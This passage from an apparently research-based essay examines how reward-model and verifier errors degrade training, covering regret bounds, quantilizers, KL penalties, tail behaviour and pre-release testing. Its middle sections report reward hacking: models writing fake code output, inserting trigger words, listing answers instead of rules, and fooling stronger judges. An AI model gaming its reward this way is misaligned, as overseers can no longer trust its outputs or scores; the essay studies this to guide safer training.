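The average error in the worked example is 0.01, about 26 times the limit. If the errors were of the same kind, meeting the limit would require at most one bad output in 2,560 and a ranking accuracy of about 99.9%. That accuracy would be hard to confirm with comparisons like Jha's, in which expert and crowd raters sometimes chose opposite winners.

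In the example, the bound is too cautious by only about a factor of 2. The bound includes that factor because a reward model can underrate the best outputs as well as overrate bad ones. The example's reward model never underrates anything, so regret is at most $Ce$ and the limit on $e$ doubles to about 0.0008. With 64 drafts, bad outputs at roughly that rate would produce a regret of 0.05.

The calculation is closer to the worst-case sum for a stack of spacers than to the root-sum-square. Best-of-n favours drafts whose scores are too high, so errors in opposite directions don't offset each other. A developer who knows only $e$ must therefore assume that all the error is in the scores of the outputs that optimisation will favour. Knowing more would permit a looser limit, and a developer who could show that no score was wrong by more than 0.02 could ignore $C$. Nobody can show this for a reward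 model that has to score any text a chatbot might write.

### Running below the rating

A company that can't reduce $e$ can reduce $C$ by drawing fewer drafts. Under the bound, halving the number of drafts doubles the error that the company can tolerate. With an average error of 0.01, it can draw at most two drafts if it wants to guarantee a regret below 0.05.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more efficient way to limit optimisation, called a quantilizer. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes how it works. The designer chooses a starting distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score and picks at random from, say, the top 10% instead of taking the best. No action becomes more than ten times as probable as before, so the expected harm is at most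 ten times that of picking from the whole distribution. For the top 1%, the limit is 100 times.

In the worked example, the top tenth of outputs by proxy reward consists of all the bad outputs and the best of the good ones. The quantilizer therefore picks a bad output 10% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.86. Best-of-10 has the same cap and about the same chance of picking a bad output, but its average true reward is only 0.82 because it sometimes draws ten mediocre outputs. Taylor proved that for a given cap on how much any action's probability may rise, no other method earns a higher score. The choice of cap still matters, because a quantilizer that picked from the top 1% would choose only bad outputs.

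The essay *When to use quantilization* explains why ordinary maximising has no such guarantee. A maximiser puts all its weight on one action, and the hidden harm could be concentrated there. Subtracting a penalty for unusual actions doesn't help if the system still takes the single highest-scoring action. Quantilizers offer a guarantee only if flaws in the score can make an action much worse than it appears but not much better, and if the starting distribution has low hidden harm on average. If losses have a known, tolerable limit, the designer might as well maximise. If hidden effects can be unlimited in both directions, there is no limit to how badly even a quantilizer can do, and only imitating the starting distribution is safe. The essay treats this last case as the right model for a fully general, autonomous task, the kind that worries Byrnes.

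The cap also limits what such a system can achieve. If people would hit on a brilliant business plan once in a million attempts, a quantilizer choosing from the top tenth will find it at most once in 100,000. That is probably too rare for an owner who wants an AI to build the next Amazon. The cap weakens when the system makes a series of choices. Picking from the top tenth at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions 10 billion times as probable as it was under the starting distribution. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and that their safety depends strongly on the starting distribution.

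### The leash in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no n to set, so developers rely on the KL penalty, whose weight $\beta$ determines how far training moves the system. If training finds the best balance between score and penalty, it multiplies each output's probability by $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. In the worked example, bad outputs make up 9% of the trained system's answers when $\beta$ is 0.1, and 50% when it is 0.01.

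The economist Joshua Gans calls a related result "Goodhart amplification", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, treats the reward as a weighted average of an output's true acceptability and a spurious feature that raters happened to favour. In his example, the true part has a weight of 60%:

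| Output | Starting probability | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Y | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Z | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, the reward correctly ranks X above Y and orders 92% of random pairs of different outputs correctly, which is better than the company's chatbot does. Moderate optimisation shifts probability from Y to X and raises average acceptability from 0.743 to about 0.86. But Z has the highest reward, 0.02 above X's, and stronger optimisation (a smaller $\beta$) increasingly favours Z. Training multiplies the odds of Z against X by about 7 at a $\beta$ of 0.01, by 55 at 0.005, and by almost 3,000 at 0.0025. Average acceptability falls below its starting level when $\beta$ drops below about 0.008, and it approaches 0.4 as $\beta$ approaches zero.

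Gans recommends a stronger KL penalty for companies that have to build preferences into the model during training. He would prefer that companies keep a broadly capable model and apply preferences afterwards when they can, for example by choosing among several drafts. This makes the preferences easier to change later, but it doesn't correct the reward. With 64 drafts, Z would appear at least once 73% of the time, and best-of-64 would choose it whenever it appeared.

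The KL penalty also fails to limit how much more probable any one output becomes, because it limits only the system's average drift. Training could make an output a million times as probable, from one in a billion to one in a thousand, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013. This can't matter much if scores lie between 0 and 1, because the output is still rare and its score can be wrong by at most 1, but it can matter a great deal if scores have no upper limit.

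*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out when a small reward error stays small under optimisation. It treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and examines how quickly large errors become rare. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential curve as $t$ grows. Suppose the chance is $1/t^3$, so that one output in a billion has an error above 1,000. A system that produced such outputs 1% of the time would gain at least 10 points of average proxy reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.15 from the original system. If it instead produced outputs with errors above a million, once in 100,000 outputs, it would still gain at least 10 points, but the divergence would be about 0.0003. Nearly all its outputs would be the same as before, so its true reward would hardly change.

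When errors are heavy-tailed, the average proxy reward can rise without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero and the true reward does not improve. Kwa and colleagues proved that such systems exist, but not that training will produce them. They think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together. They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty can raise the true reward to any level.

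They tested which case is more realistic on two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model and 16,000 outputs of a chat model with the larger one, then searched for strings that the larger one scored unusually highly. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. Even the best string they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13 and raise average reward by less than 0.03. However, the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings, and today's reward models may behave differently.

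A developer can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but this causes problems when the real stakes are also heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to avoid a huge loss over a smaller one if its reward was the same for every loss beyond some point.

The assumption of independence is harder to satisfy, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate it. The reward in the worked example has an upper limit, so its errors are light-tailed, but they all fall on worthless outputs, and heavy optimisation still ruins the result. Optimisation can also fail when errors don't favour bad outputs on average. Suppose that scores are exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for mediocre ones, with the noise as likely to lower a score as to raise it. If the noise is large enough, the highest scores go to mediocre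 answers whose scores it raised, and heavy optimisation selects those instead of the very good answers. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why earlier experiments found over-optimisation in reward models whose tails seem light.

### Small errors about people

The bound takes the average error $e$ as given, but part of that error comes from wrong assumptions about the people who supplied the data. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studied systems that infer a reward from people's behaviour. Such a system needs an assumption about how people act on their goals, usually that they choose better actions more often than worse ones. People are also short-sighted, overconfident and clumsy, so the assumption is always a little wrong.

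Hong and colleagues first prove that a small error in the assumed model of a person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. The result applies to tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of observed actions and any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible person who fits within that limit and would have made the observed choices, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The proof constructs someone who behaves as assumed except in a tiny range around each observed action. They call this construction adversarial and doubt that it would occur in practice.

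They get a much better result by assuming that people's choices respond smoothly to their goals. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. (The technical condition is that the probability of each action is strongly log-concave in the reward's parameters.) Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{squared error in the reward's parameters}\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

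where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the person's real behaviour is from the assumed behaviour, on average over the situations they meet, and $c$ is larger when choices reveal more about the goal. Because the left side is a squared error, the guarantee improves slowly. To cut the guaranteed error in the parameters to a tenth, researchers would have to make their model of the person 100 times better.

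Experiments agreed with the optimistic theorem. In simple grid worlds and a moon-landing game, Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged the physics or were still learning. They also collected landings from ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. In each case, the error in the inferred reward shrank without sudden jumps as the assumed behaviour came closer to the real behaviour. The tests were easy in one respect, because the system had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad. A chatbot's reward model has billions of parameters, and nobody knows whether the smoothness condition holds for it.

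The theorem also bounds only the error in the reward, not the regret of a system that optimises it. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments would amplify even a small difference between the inferred and true rewards, so they could not bound the loss in performance without knowing the system's environment. A developer who reduces $e$ with better models of people therefore still has to control $C$.

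### When training does not find the error

The bound describes the worst that optimisation could do. Real training is slow and may stop long before it has exploited an error. It may also fail to exploit a good reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that a reward model with perfect ranking accuracy can be very poor for training a language model if it gives nearly equal scores to all the outputs the language model is likely to produce, because the scores then provide almost no training signal.

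*Reward variance* measures how spread out a reward model's scores are over the language model's own outputs. The training time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power of −1/3, so if the variance falls a thousandfold, the minimum time rises tenfold. Low variance doesn't hinder best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. A reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, however close together its scores are. Requiring a minimum ranking accuracy therefore makes more sense for a company that selects among drafts than for one that trains on the scores.

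In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model against several reward models, with another reward model serving as the true reward. They made one perfectly accurate reward model by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order, which gave it a variance of 0.11. The ordinary reward models had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 but ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own outputs correctly. The perfectly accurate model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones did. Early in training, one imperfect reward model worked better than the true reward itself.

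After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own outputs. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy usually does harm, since it partly reflects an artificial reward model that Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but slow to train with. A measure combining variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Accuracy matters more as training continues. With an imperfect reward model, the true reward stopped rising sooner and could start to fall through reward hacking.

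Reward variance depends on the language model as well as the reward model. When Razin and colleagues paired four public reward models with several language models, the best reward model differed from one language model to another. A tolerance for a reward model would therefore have to specify the starting language model, as the specimen tolerance does, and the company would have to recheck the tolerance whenever it changed that language model.

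Shang and colleagues, whose work showed that some reward errors are harmless or even helpful, provide a counterweight to the worked example. Reinforcement learning changes the probability of an output in proportion to how probable the output already is, so an error on a very rare output has little influence at first. They proved that if a proxy is wrong only about a set of outputs $Z$, training on it gives nearly the same system as training on the true reward, provided that

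$$\pi_0(Z) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta\, \exp(10B^2T)}$$

Here $\pi_0(Z)$ is the starting probability of those outputs, $\Delta$ is the largest error, $T$ is the length of training, and $B$ is the size of the largest vector that the model uses to describe an output. The probability of any group of outputs then differs between the two systems by at most $\varepsilon$.

The guarantee weakens quickly as training goes on. With $\Delta$ and $B$ set to 1 and an allowed difference of 5 percentage points, the bad 1% in the worked example satisfies the condition only until $T$ reaches about 0.23. At $T = 1$, bad outputs would have to make up less than five in a million to satisfy it. A brief training run may therefore not exploit a rare error that best-of-64 would exploit nearly half the time, but the guarantee is of little use to a company that trains for long.

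The proof also simplifies training by assuming a single prompt, a model whose preferences among outputs depend linearly on its parameters, and training steps that follow the exact direction of improvement instead of an estimate from samples. Shang and colleagues therefore tested some of the proof's implications on real language models. In one experiment, each answer had to meet two requirements, and one reward gave half marks for meeting either. When one requirement was much easier than the other at the start, the model trained on this reward sometimes learned only the easy one. It could learn both from a reward that gave no marks for partial success, even though that reward looks less informative. When the two requirements were about equally easy at the start, both rewards tended to work well.

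They also trained each of four small language models against 13 reward models, using a separate reward model as the true reward. Plain ranking accuracy and the versions adjusted for harm all had correlations below 0.4 with the gain in true reward, and some correlations were negative. Giving less weight to improbable outputs did not consistently help, although the theory suggests that errors on them matter little. A company that wants to use a reward model for reinforcement learning can't yet reliably predict the result from any of these scores.

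## Finding a tolerance by experiment

A company that can't predict how a reward model's errors will affect training can try to measure the effect. It takes a reward it trusts, adds errors at a known rate, trains a model on the result and checks how much worse the model is. If errors in 10% of verdicts lower accuracy by one point and errors in 30% lower it by five, a company willing to lose two points knows its limit is somewhere between 10% and 30%. Several research groups ran such experiments in 2026, mostly on code and arithmetic, where a program can check the answers.

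### Over-optimisation curves

Researchers were fitting curves to this kind of damage some years earlier. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model as the true reward and trained language models against others that imitated it. They measured optimisation pressure by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Under reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward was close to

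$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the proxy reward model and the amount of data behind it. The slope of this curve is $\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta$, so true reward peaks at

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

and then falls. At about 2.7 times that distance, the whole gain is gone.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.4. True reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 20, with a gain of 1.79. A developer who estimated $\beta$ at 0.36 would train to a divergence of 35 and still gain 1.71. One who estimated it at 0.3 would train to 106 and gain only 0.69. True reward changes little near its peak, but a developer who fits the curve badly can lose most of the benefit of training.

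The same formula fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how much KL divergence to allow for a given number of human comparisons.

A company could save money by measuring a limit on a small model and applying it to a large one, but the limit may not hold for the large model. Gao and colleagues did find that larger language models reached their peak at about the same KL divergence as smaller ones. However, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) found that a more capable agent can respond to the same faulty reward in a completely different way. Pan and colleagues wrote nine faulty rewards for simulations of road traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and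 a video game, then varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing their size. True reward fell as capability rose in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly.

In one traffic simulation, agents were meant to shorten journeys, but their proxy reward was the average speed of the cars. Small agents learned to merge a car smoothly onto the motorway. Larger agents stopped the car on the slip road so that the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time, because the stopped car's passengers were stuck. A curve fitted to the small agents' results would not have predicted this change.

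### Random errors

Most of the 2026 experiments use verifiers, whose verdicts can be wrong in only two ways. A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a right answer that it rejects. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that when these errors are random, the direction of learning depends on a single number:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

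The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Rad and colleagues study a common training method that draws several answers to each prompt and makes the ones that score above the group's average more probable. On average a right answer earns a reward equal to the TPR and a wrong one earns the FPR, so right answers tend to come out ahead whenever $J$ is positive. In their simplified model, the probability $p$ of a wrong answer changes at the rate

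$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the spread of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers eventually die out, and if it is negative, they take over. Errors that leave $J$ positive change only the speed. A verifier that rejects 30% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.5, and training with it takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier.

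Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training.

| False positives | False negatives | $J$ | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
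| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Training improved the model even when the verifier rejected 70% of right answers. But the verifier's errors reduced the gain, because training stopped after 1,410 steps. At a $J$ of 0.7 the model gained 5.8 points instead of 8.0, and a company with a fixed budget would have to accept that loss. Rad and colleagues show that with a KL penalty, training settles at a point where some wrong answers remain, so the loss would be permanent.

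Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, came closest to measuring a tolerance curve. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and tested it on 90 others, scoring it mainly by the share of unit tests its programs passed. For a random share of prompts, they flipped the test results of every answer in the group. This is how far the best score in each run fell below the average of 90.0% without errors:

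| Share of groups flipped | Runs | Average loss (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 1.2 | −3.5 to 5.9 |
| 10% | 6 | 0.6 | −1.4 to 2.6 |
| 15% | 4 | 0.8 | −1.0 to 2.6 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.4 | −1.2 to 2.0 |
| 25% | 4 | 1.7 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| 30% | 4 | 2.1 | 0.4 to 3.7 |
| 40% | 4 | 8.3 | 3.0 to 13.7 |
| 50% | 4 | 30.1 | 12.2 to 48.1 |

The loss is small up to 30% and then grows very quickly. If a company judged each rate separately and wanted to be confident of losing no more than 3 points, it would accept an error rate of 20% and reject one of 5%, which is absurd. The interval at 5% is wide only because there were three runs and they varied a lot. It makes more sense to fit a curve to all the rates. Plesner and colleagues say that their results do not establish a general threshold.

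The same rate of random error can also do different amounts of damage. At a 10% error rate, flipping whole groups lowered Qwen3 8B's score by about 1 point, while flipping individual test results lowered it by 4.6. When a whole group flips, training pushes in exactly the wrong direction for that prompt, but the other 90% of prompts outweigh it. Flipping individual results scrambles the order of answers within nearly every group.

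The choice of model matters even more. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. In one, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with 40% of questions flipped, against 76% without errors, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped. In another, which used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, and the size of the drop depended strongly on the model.

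### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A reward model tends to repeat its mistakes. If it overrates confident answers, it does so in every training step, and the system can learn to be confident. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared such systematic errors with random ones in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so the researchers always knew the right answer, and built specific faults into the verifier. The table gives the share of new questions that each trained model answered correctly.

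| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers laid out in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
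| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models avoided the format fault by changing their layout, so it did almost no damage. Rewarding "Certainly" did more. The models opened with the word and usually still did the sum, but once nearly every answer earned full reward, the reward no longer favored better answers. Rewarding "python" destroyed their ability. They learned to write something that looked like Python code and then made up its output.

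To find out what separates these cases, Egashira and colleagues trained 51 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. They looked at how often the starting model used each phrase and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases tended to cause a collapse if they were linked to bad answers and to stop progress early if they were linked to good ones. Rare phrases linked to bad answers usually disappeared. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the starting model's outputs, and the model rewarded for using it got 2% of its answers right because it repeated the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9% and was linked to similarly bad answers, but rewarding it did almost no harm.

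Results like these are hard to fit with a tolerance curve. Fewer verifier errors can even make the models less accurate. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of nearly right answers that the verifier accepted, keeping only those on one side of the true value, and the models were less accurate than with the full range. Accepting errors on only one side pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate, whereas the full range rewarded errors in both directions equally.

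A company also cannot assume that a fault harmless to one model will be harmless to the next. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the fault that ruined the other two models had no effect on it. A company that tested its verifier only on that model would have missed the fault.

An experiment can also mislead by ending too early. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) trained Olmo-3-7B to find rules that explain a set of examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The verifier checked only whether the output labelled each example correctly, so a model could also pass by listing which trains went east. For the first 250 steps, the proxy reward and the true reward rose together, so an experiment that ended there would have missed the verifier's flaw. The model then began using the shortcut, and by step 500 the two rewards differed by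 about 3.5 points out of 10.

Helff and colleagues closed the loophole by renaming the trains before checking the rule, so that a list of names fails but a real rule still works. They also found the shortcut in finished models. GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI released in 2025, used it on none of 1,000 tasks at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort. An error limit may therefore have to specify a model's reasoning effort as well as its training time.

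### A fault that training did not exploit

Researchers had designed all these faults, or chosen them because they looked easy to exploit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied faults already present in a widely used set of programming problems. Each problem comes with about three tests. A later project added about 105 more for each, and 15% of the starting model's solutions that passed the original tests failed the new ones.

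Zhang trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the weak tests as the reward and another with the stronger tests, and repeated the comparison five times. Before training, Zhang set a tolerance of 1.5 points, the largest loss that would count as acceptable. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but on new problems the model trained with them scored 0.2 points lower than the one trained with the stronger tests. The 95% upper bound on that loss was 0.75 points, half the tolerance.

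The weak tests probably did so little harm because the wrong programs had nothing in common for the model to learn. On the problem where the tests most persistently rewarded wrong programs, all 55 of those programs were different, and the untrained models already made the same kind of mistakes. Zhang also trained two other small models for 800 steps, twice as long, and the share of wrong programs that earned a reward did not grow. For one of these models, however, the experiment was too small to rule out an increase of a few percentage points. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

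Gupta and Joshi conclude from the studies they review that the kind of error a verifier makes affects training more than the number of errors does. Random errors usually just delay progress, while false positives that a model can learn to trigger can halt it or cause a collapse. Errors that the model can't trigger do gradual or limited damage. The evidence supports this conclusion, although random errors can sometimes do more serious harm, as happened with Llama. The evidence is also narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and the tasks were mostly mathematical.

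Exploitable errors need a rule like the FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures rather than a maximum rate. A company could require that no known trick earn a high reward for a dangerous answer, even if the starting model almost never uses that trick, and set maximum rates for the remaining errors.

### Whether to limit ranking accuracy

The company that began with a figure of one wrong pair in ten was measuring ranking accuracy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen et al., 2024) found only a weak positive relation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the system trained on it, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different systems. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen et al., 2024) found that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones. That study used small models that are now old, but Razin and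 colleagues' later work on reward variance offers one explanation for its result. A language model learns slowly from a reward model that gives similar scores to everything, even if the reward model is accurate.

Studies of verifiers also suggest that accuracy doesn't reliably predict how much a verifier will improve the trained model. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify, a verifier, was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker, yet improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. In another study, a judge working from a checklist was less accurate on a standard benchmark than specialised reward models but trained better systems.

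Accuracy is still useful for ruling out very bad reward models. In one set of experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a model worse than it was before training, and judges with 92% or more improved it. A company could reasonably refuse to train on any reward model below a minimum accuracy, as long as it doesn't treat meeting the minimum as evidence of safety.

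The minimum would also have to specify the test set. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports that models score about 20 points lower on it than on its predecessor. Gupta and Joshi found that 18 AI judges scored between 56% and 85% on the harder half of a set of disputed grading criteria. A single figure can also combine two very different error rates. One mathematical reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones.

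The tolerance should limit the loss in true performance after training. Shang and colleagues' severity-weighted versions of ranking accuracy may help a company choose which reward models to try first, but they don't predict that loss well enough to replace measuring it. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers also report both error rates on the trained model's own outputs, at the start and end of training. A rise in false positives over that period would show that the model was learning to exploit the reward.

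### Whether human labels are precise enough

For a chatbot, the true performance has to come from people, and people disagree. The raters who supplied comparisons for OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every pair has a right answer and each rater independently gets it wrong with probability $q$, two raters agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

An agreement rate of 73% then implies that each rater is wrong about 16% of the time. A perfect reward model would agree with a single rater on only 84% of pairs, and a model that misordered 10% of pairs would agree on 77%.

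Under the rule for gauges, the company's labels could be wrong on only one pair in 100, so one rater is far from accurate enough. Under the same assumptions, a majority of three raters is wrong about 7% of the time, a majority of seven 1.6%, and a majority of nine 0.8%. The company would therefore need nine ratings for every pair. To check a limit of one misordered pair in 100, it would need labels that are wrong on only one pair in 1,000.

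More votes help only if the raters' errors are independent, and they often aren't, as the disagreement between Jha's expert and crowd raters showed. Asking nine members of the crowd instead of three would only make the company more certain of the crowd's answer. Human preference labels can therefore support a loose limit, but for a strict one the company must first decide whose judgement counts and get better labels from those people. Questions of fact are easier. For example, two doctors, with a third to settle disagreements, may get close to the required precision when judging whether a dose is dangerous, but they would have to measure their own error rate to know.

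Training adds uncertainty, because two runs with the same settings give different results. Zhang's five pairs of runs measured the loss to within about 0.6 to 0.8 points at 90% confidence, and the limit was 1.5 points. That was enough to show that the loss was within the limit, but it was imprecise by engineering standards. Reducing the uncertainty to a tenth of the limit would take roughly 75 to 140 pairs of runs.

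### A procedure

A company could estimate a tolerance as follows. The worked example uses figures from Plesner and colleagues' curve, but the acceptable loss and margin are hypothetical.

1. Look for the reward's existing errors. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends *fuzzing* verifiers before training, which means feeding them many odd or deliberately bad outputs to see what they accept. The company should also grade a sample of the starting model's own answers. Zhang drew 16 solutions per problem before training, and these predicted well which problems would later reward wrong programs. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would have removed about half of the false positives.

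2. Decide what loss is acceptable, and write it down before training. In the example the company accepts 3 points.

3. Add errors to the best reward available, at several rates and of several kinds. The company should include random errors, errors that repeat on the same prompts, and tricks that a model might learn, such as sounding confident or citing a source that doesn't exist. It should also train on the reward with nothing added, for comparison.

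4. Train at the planned optimisation pressure, with the same starting model, method and KL penalty that the product will use. Some runs should go well past the planned length, because the model might discover a trick just after the point where training would normally stop.

5. Measure the loss with a trusted judge that played no part in training, on prompts the model hasn't seen. The training reward can't replace this judge. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a language model whose reward rose while its answers became less correct, until a correction based on audits reversed the trend.

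6. Fit a curve of loss against error rate, separately for each kind of error, and use the upper end of its confidence interval. On the figures above, random errors at a rate of 20% stay within 3 points and errors at 25% may not, so the measured limit is 20%.

7. Subtract a safety margin. Dividing by 1.5, as for an aircraft's wing, gives 13%. If the true error rate later proves to be one and a half times the company's estimate, it will still be within the measured limit. The margin belongs on the error rate and not on the loss, because losses grow so quickly above 30%.

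8. Repeat the procedure for each new starting model, and whenever the training method, the reward or the amount of optimisation changes.

This takes a lot of computing even for small models. Plesner and colleagues needed 37 training runs for their curve, each taking about 64 hours on a high-end processor. They could grade the results by running unit tests, but grading medical answers would take much more work. If one medical answer in ten is flawed, comparing two chatbots' error rates to within a percentage point takes about 7,000 graded answers from each. If two doctors each spent five minutes on every answer, grading 37 runs would take about 43,000 hours in total, or more than 20 years of full-time work for one person.

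The company may want to use an AI judge instead and check it against doctors on a small sample, but that check may not stay valid as the chatbot improves. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier working without an answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. In another study, models trained against one AI judge also learned to fool the stronger judge that was supposed to supply the true reward. Even a conventional program can be a poor reference. Zhang examined every solution that had passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones, and found that only 48% were verifiably wrong. Many of the others had failed because of faults in the stronger tests.

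A more basic weakness is that the company can add only the errors it has thought of. Someone has to guess that a chatbot might learn to cite invented sources before anyone can measure what happens when the reward favours them. A more capable model may find a trick that no smaller model could carry out, as the larger agents did when they stopped the car on the slip road. Dozens of extra training runs are also least affordable for the largest models, and the studies that Gupta and Joshi review rarely trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters.

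The procedure is therefore most useful for narrow tasks with checkable answers, where errors are mostly random or the company can find and remove the exploitable ones. This gives some support for written tolerances on small, well-defined tasks, but not for an AI that founds and runs a company, which is the case Byrnes worries about. The procedure adds errors to a trusted reward, and nobody has a trusted reward for that work.

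## Whether testing before release can show that a limit is met

Suppose the company has agreed that no more than one in a million of its medical chatbot's answers may be dangerous, and it must show before release that the trained chatbot meets this limit. Testers could ask thousands of questions and find nothing wrong. How much that proves depends on how many questions they asked and whether the chatbot behaves the same way with real users as it did with the testers.

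### The rule of three

If each answer has a probability $p$ of being dangerous, and the answers are independent, the chance of finding no dangerous answer in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The company wants to rule out any failure rate so high that a clean result would be a fluke, which by convention means a chance below 5%. The borderline rate satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

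For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If $n$ independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence (the *rule of three*). So 10,000 tests without a failure support a limit of 3 in 10,000, and supporting a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure.

Test sets for language models typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while the models in use handle billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For a service with a billion requests a day, clean tests leave room for this many failures:

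| Clean tests | Failure rate they support | Daily failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true number of failures could be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't show that. If one of the $n$ tests produces a dangerous answer, the upper limit rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so the company would need 4.7 million tests to support the same limit of one in a million. If it retrains the chatbot to remove the fault, it has a new system and must start testing again from zero.

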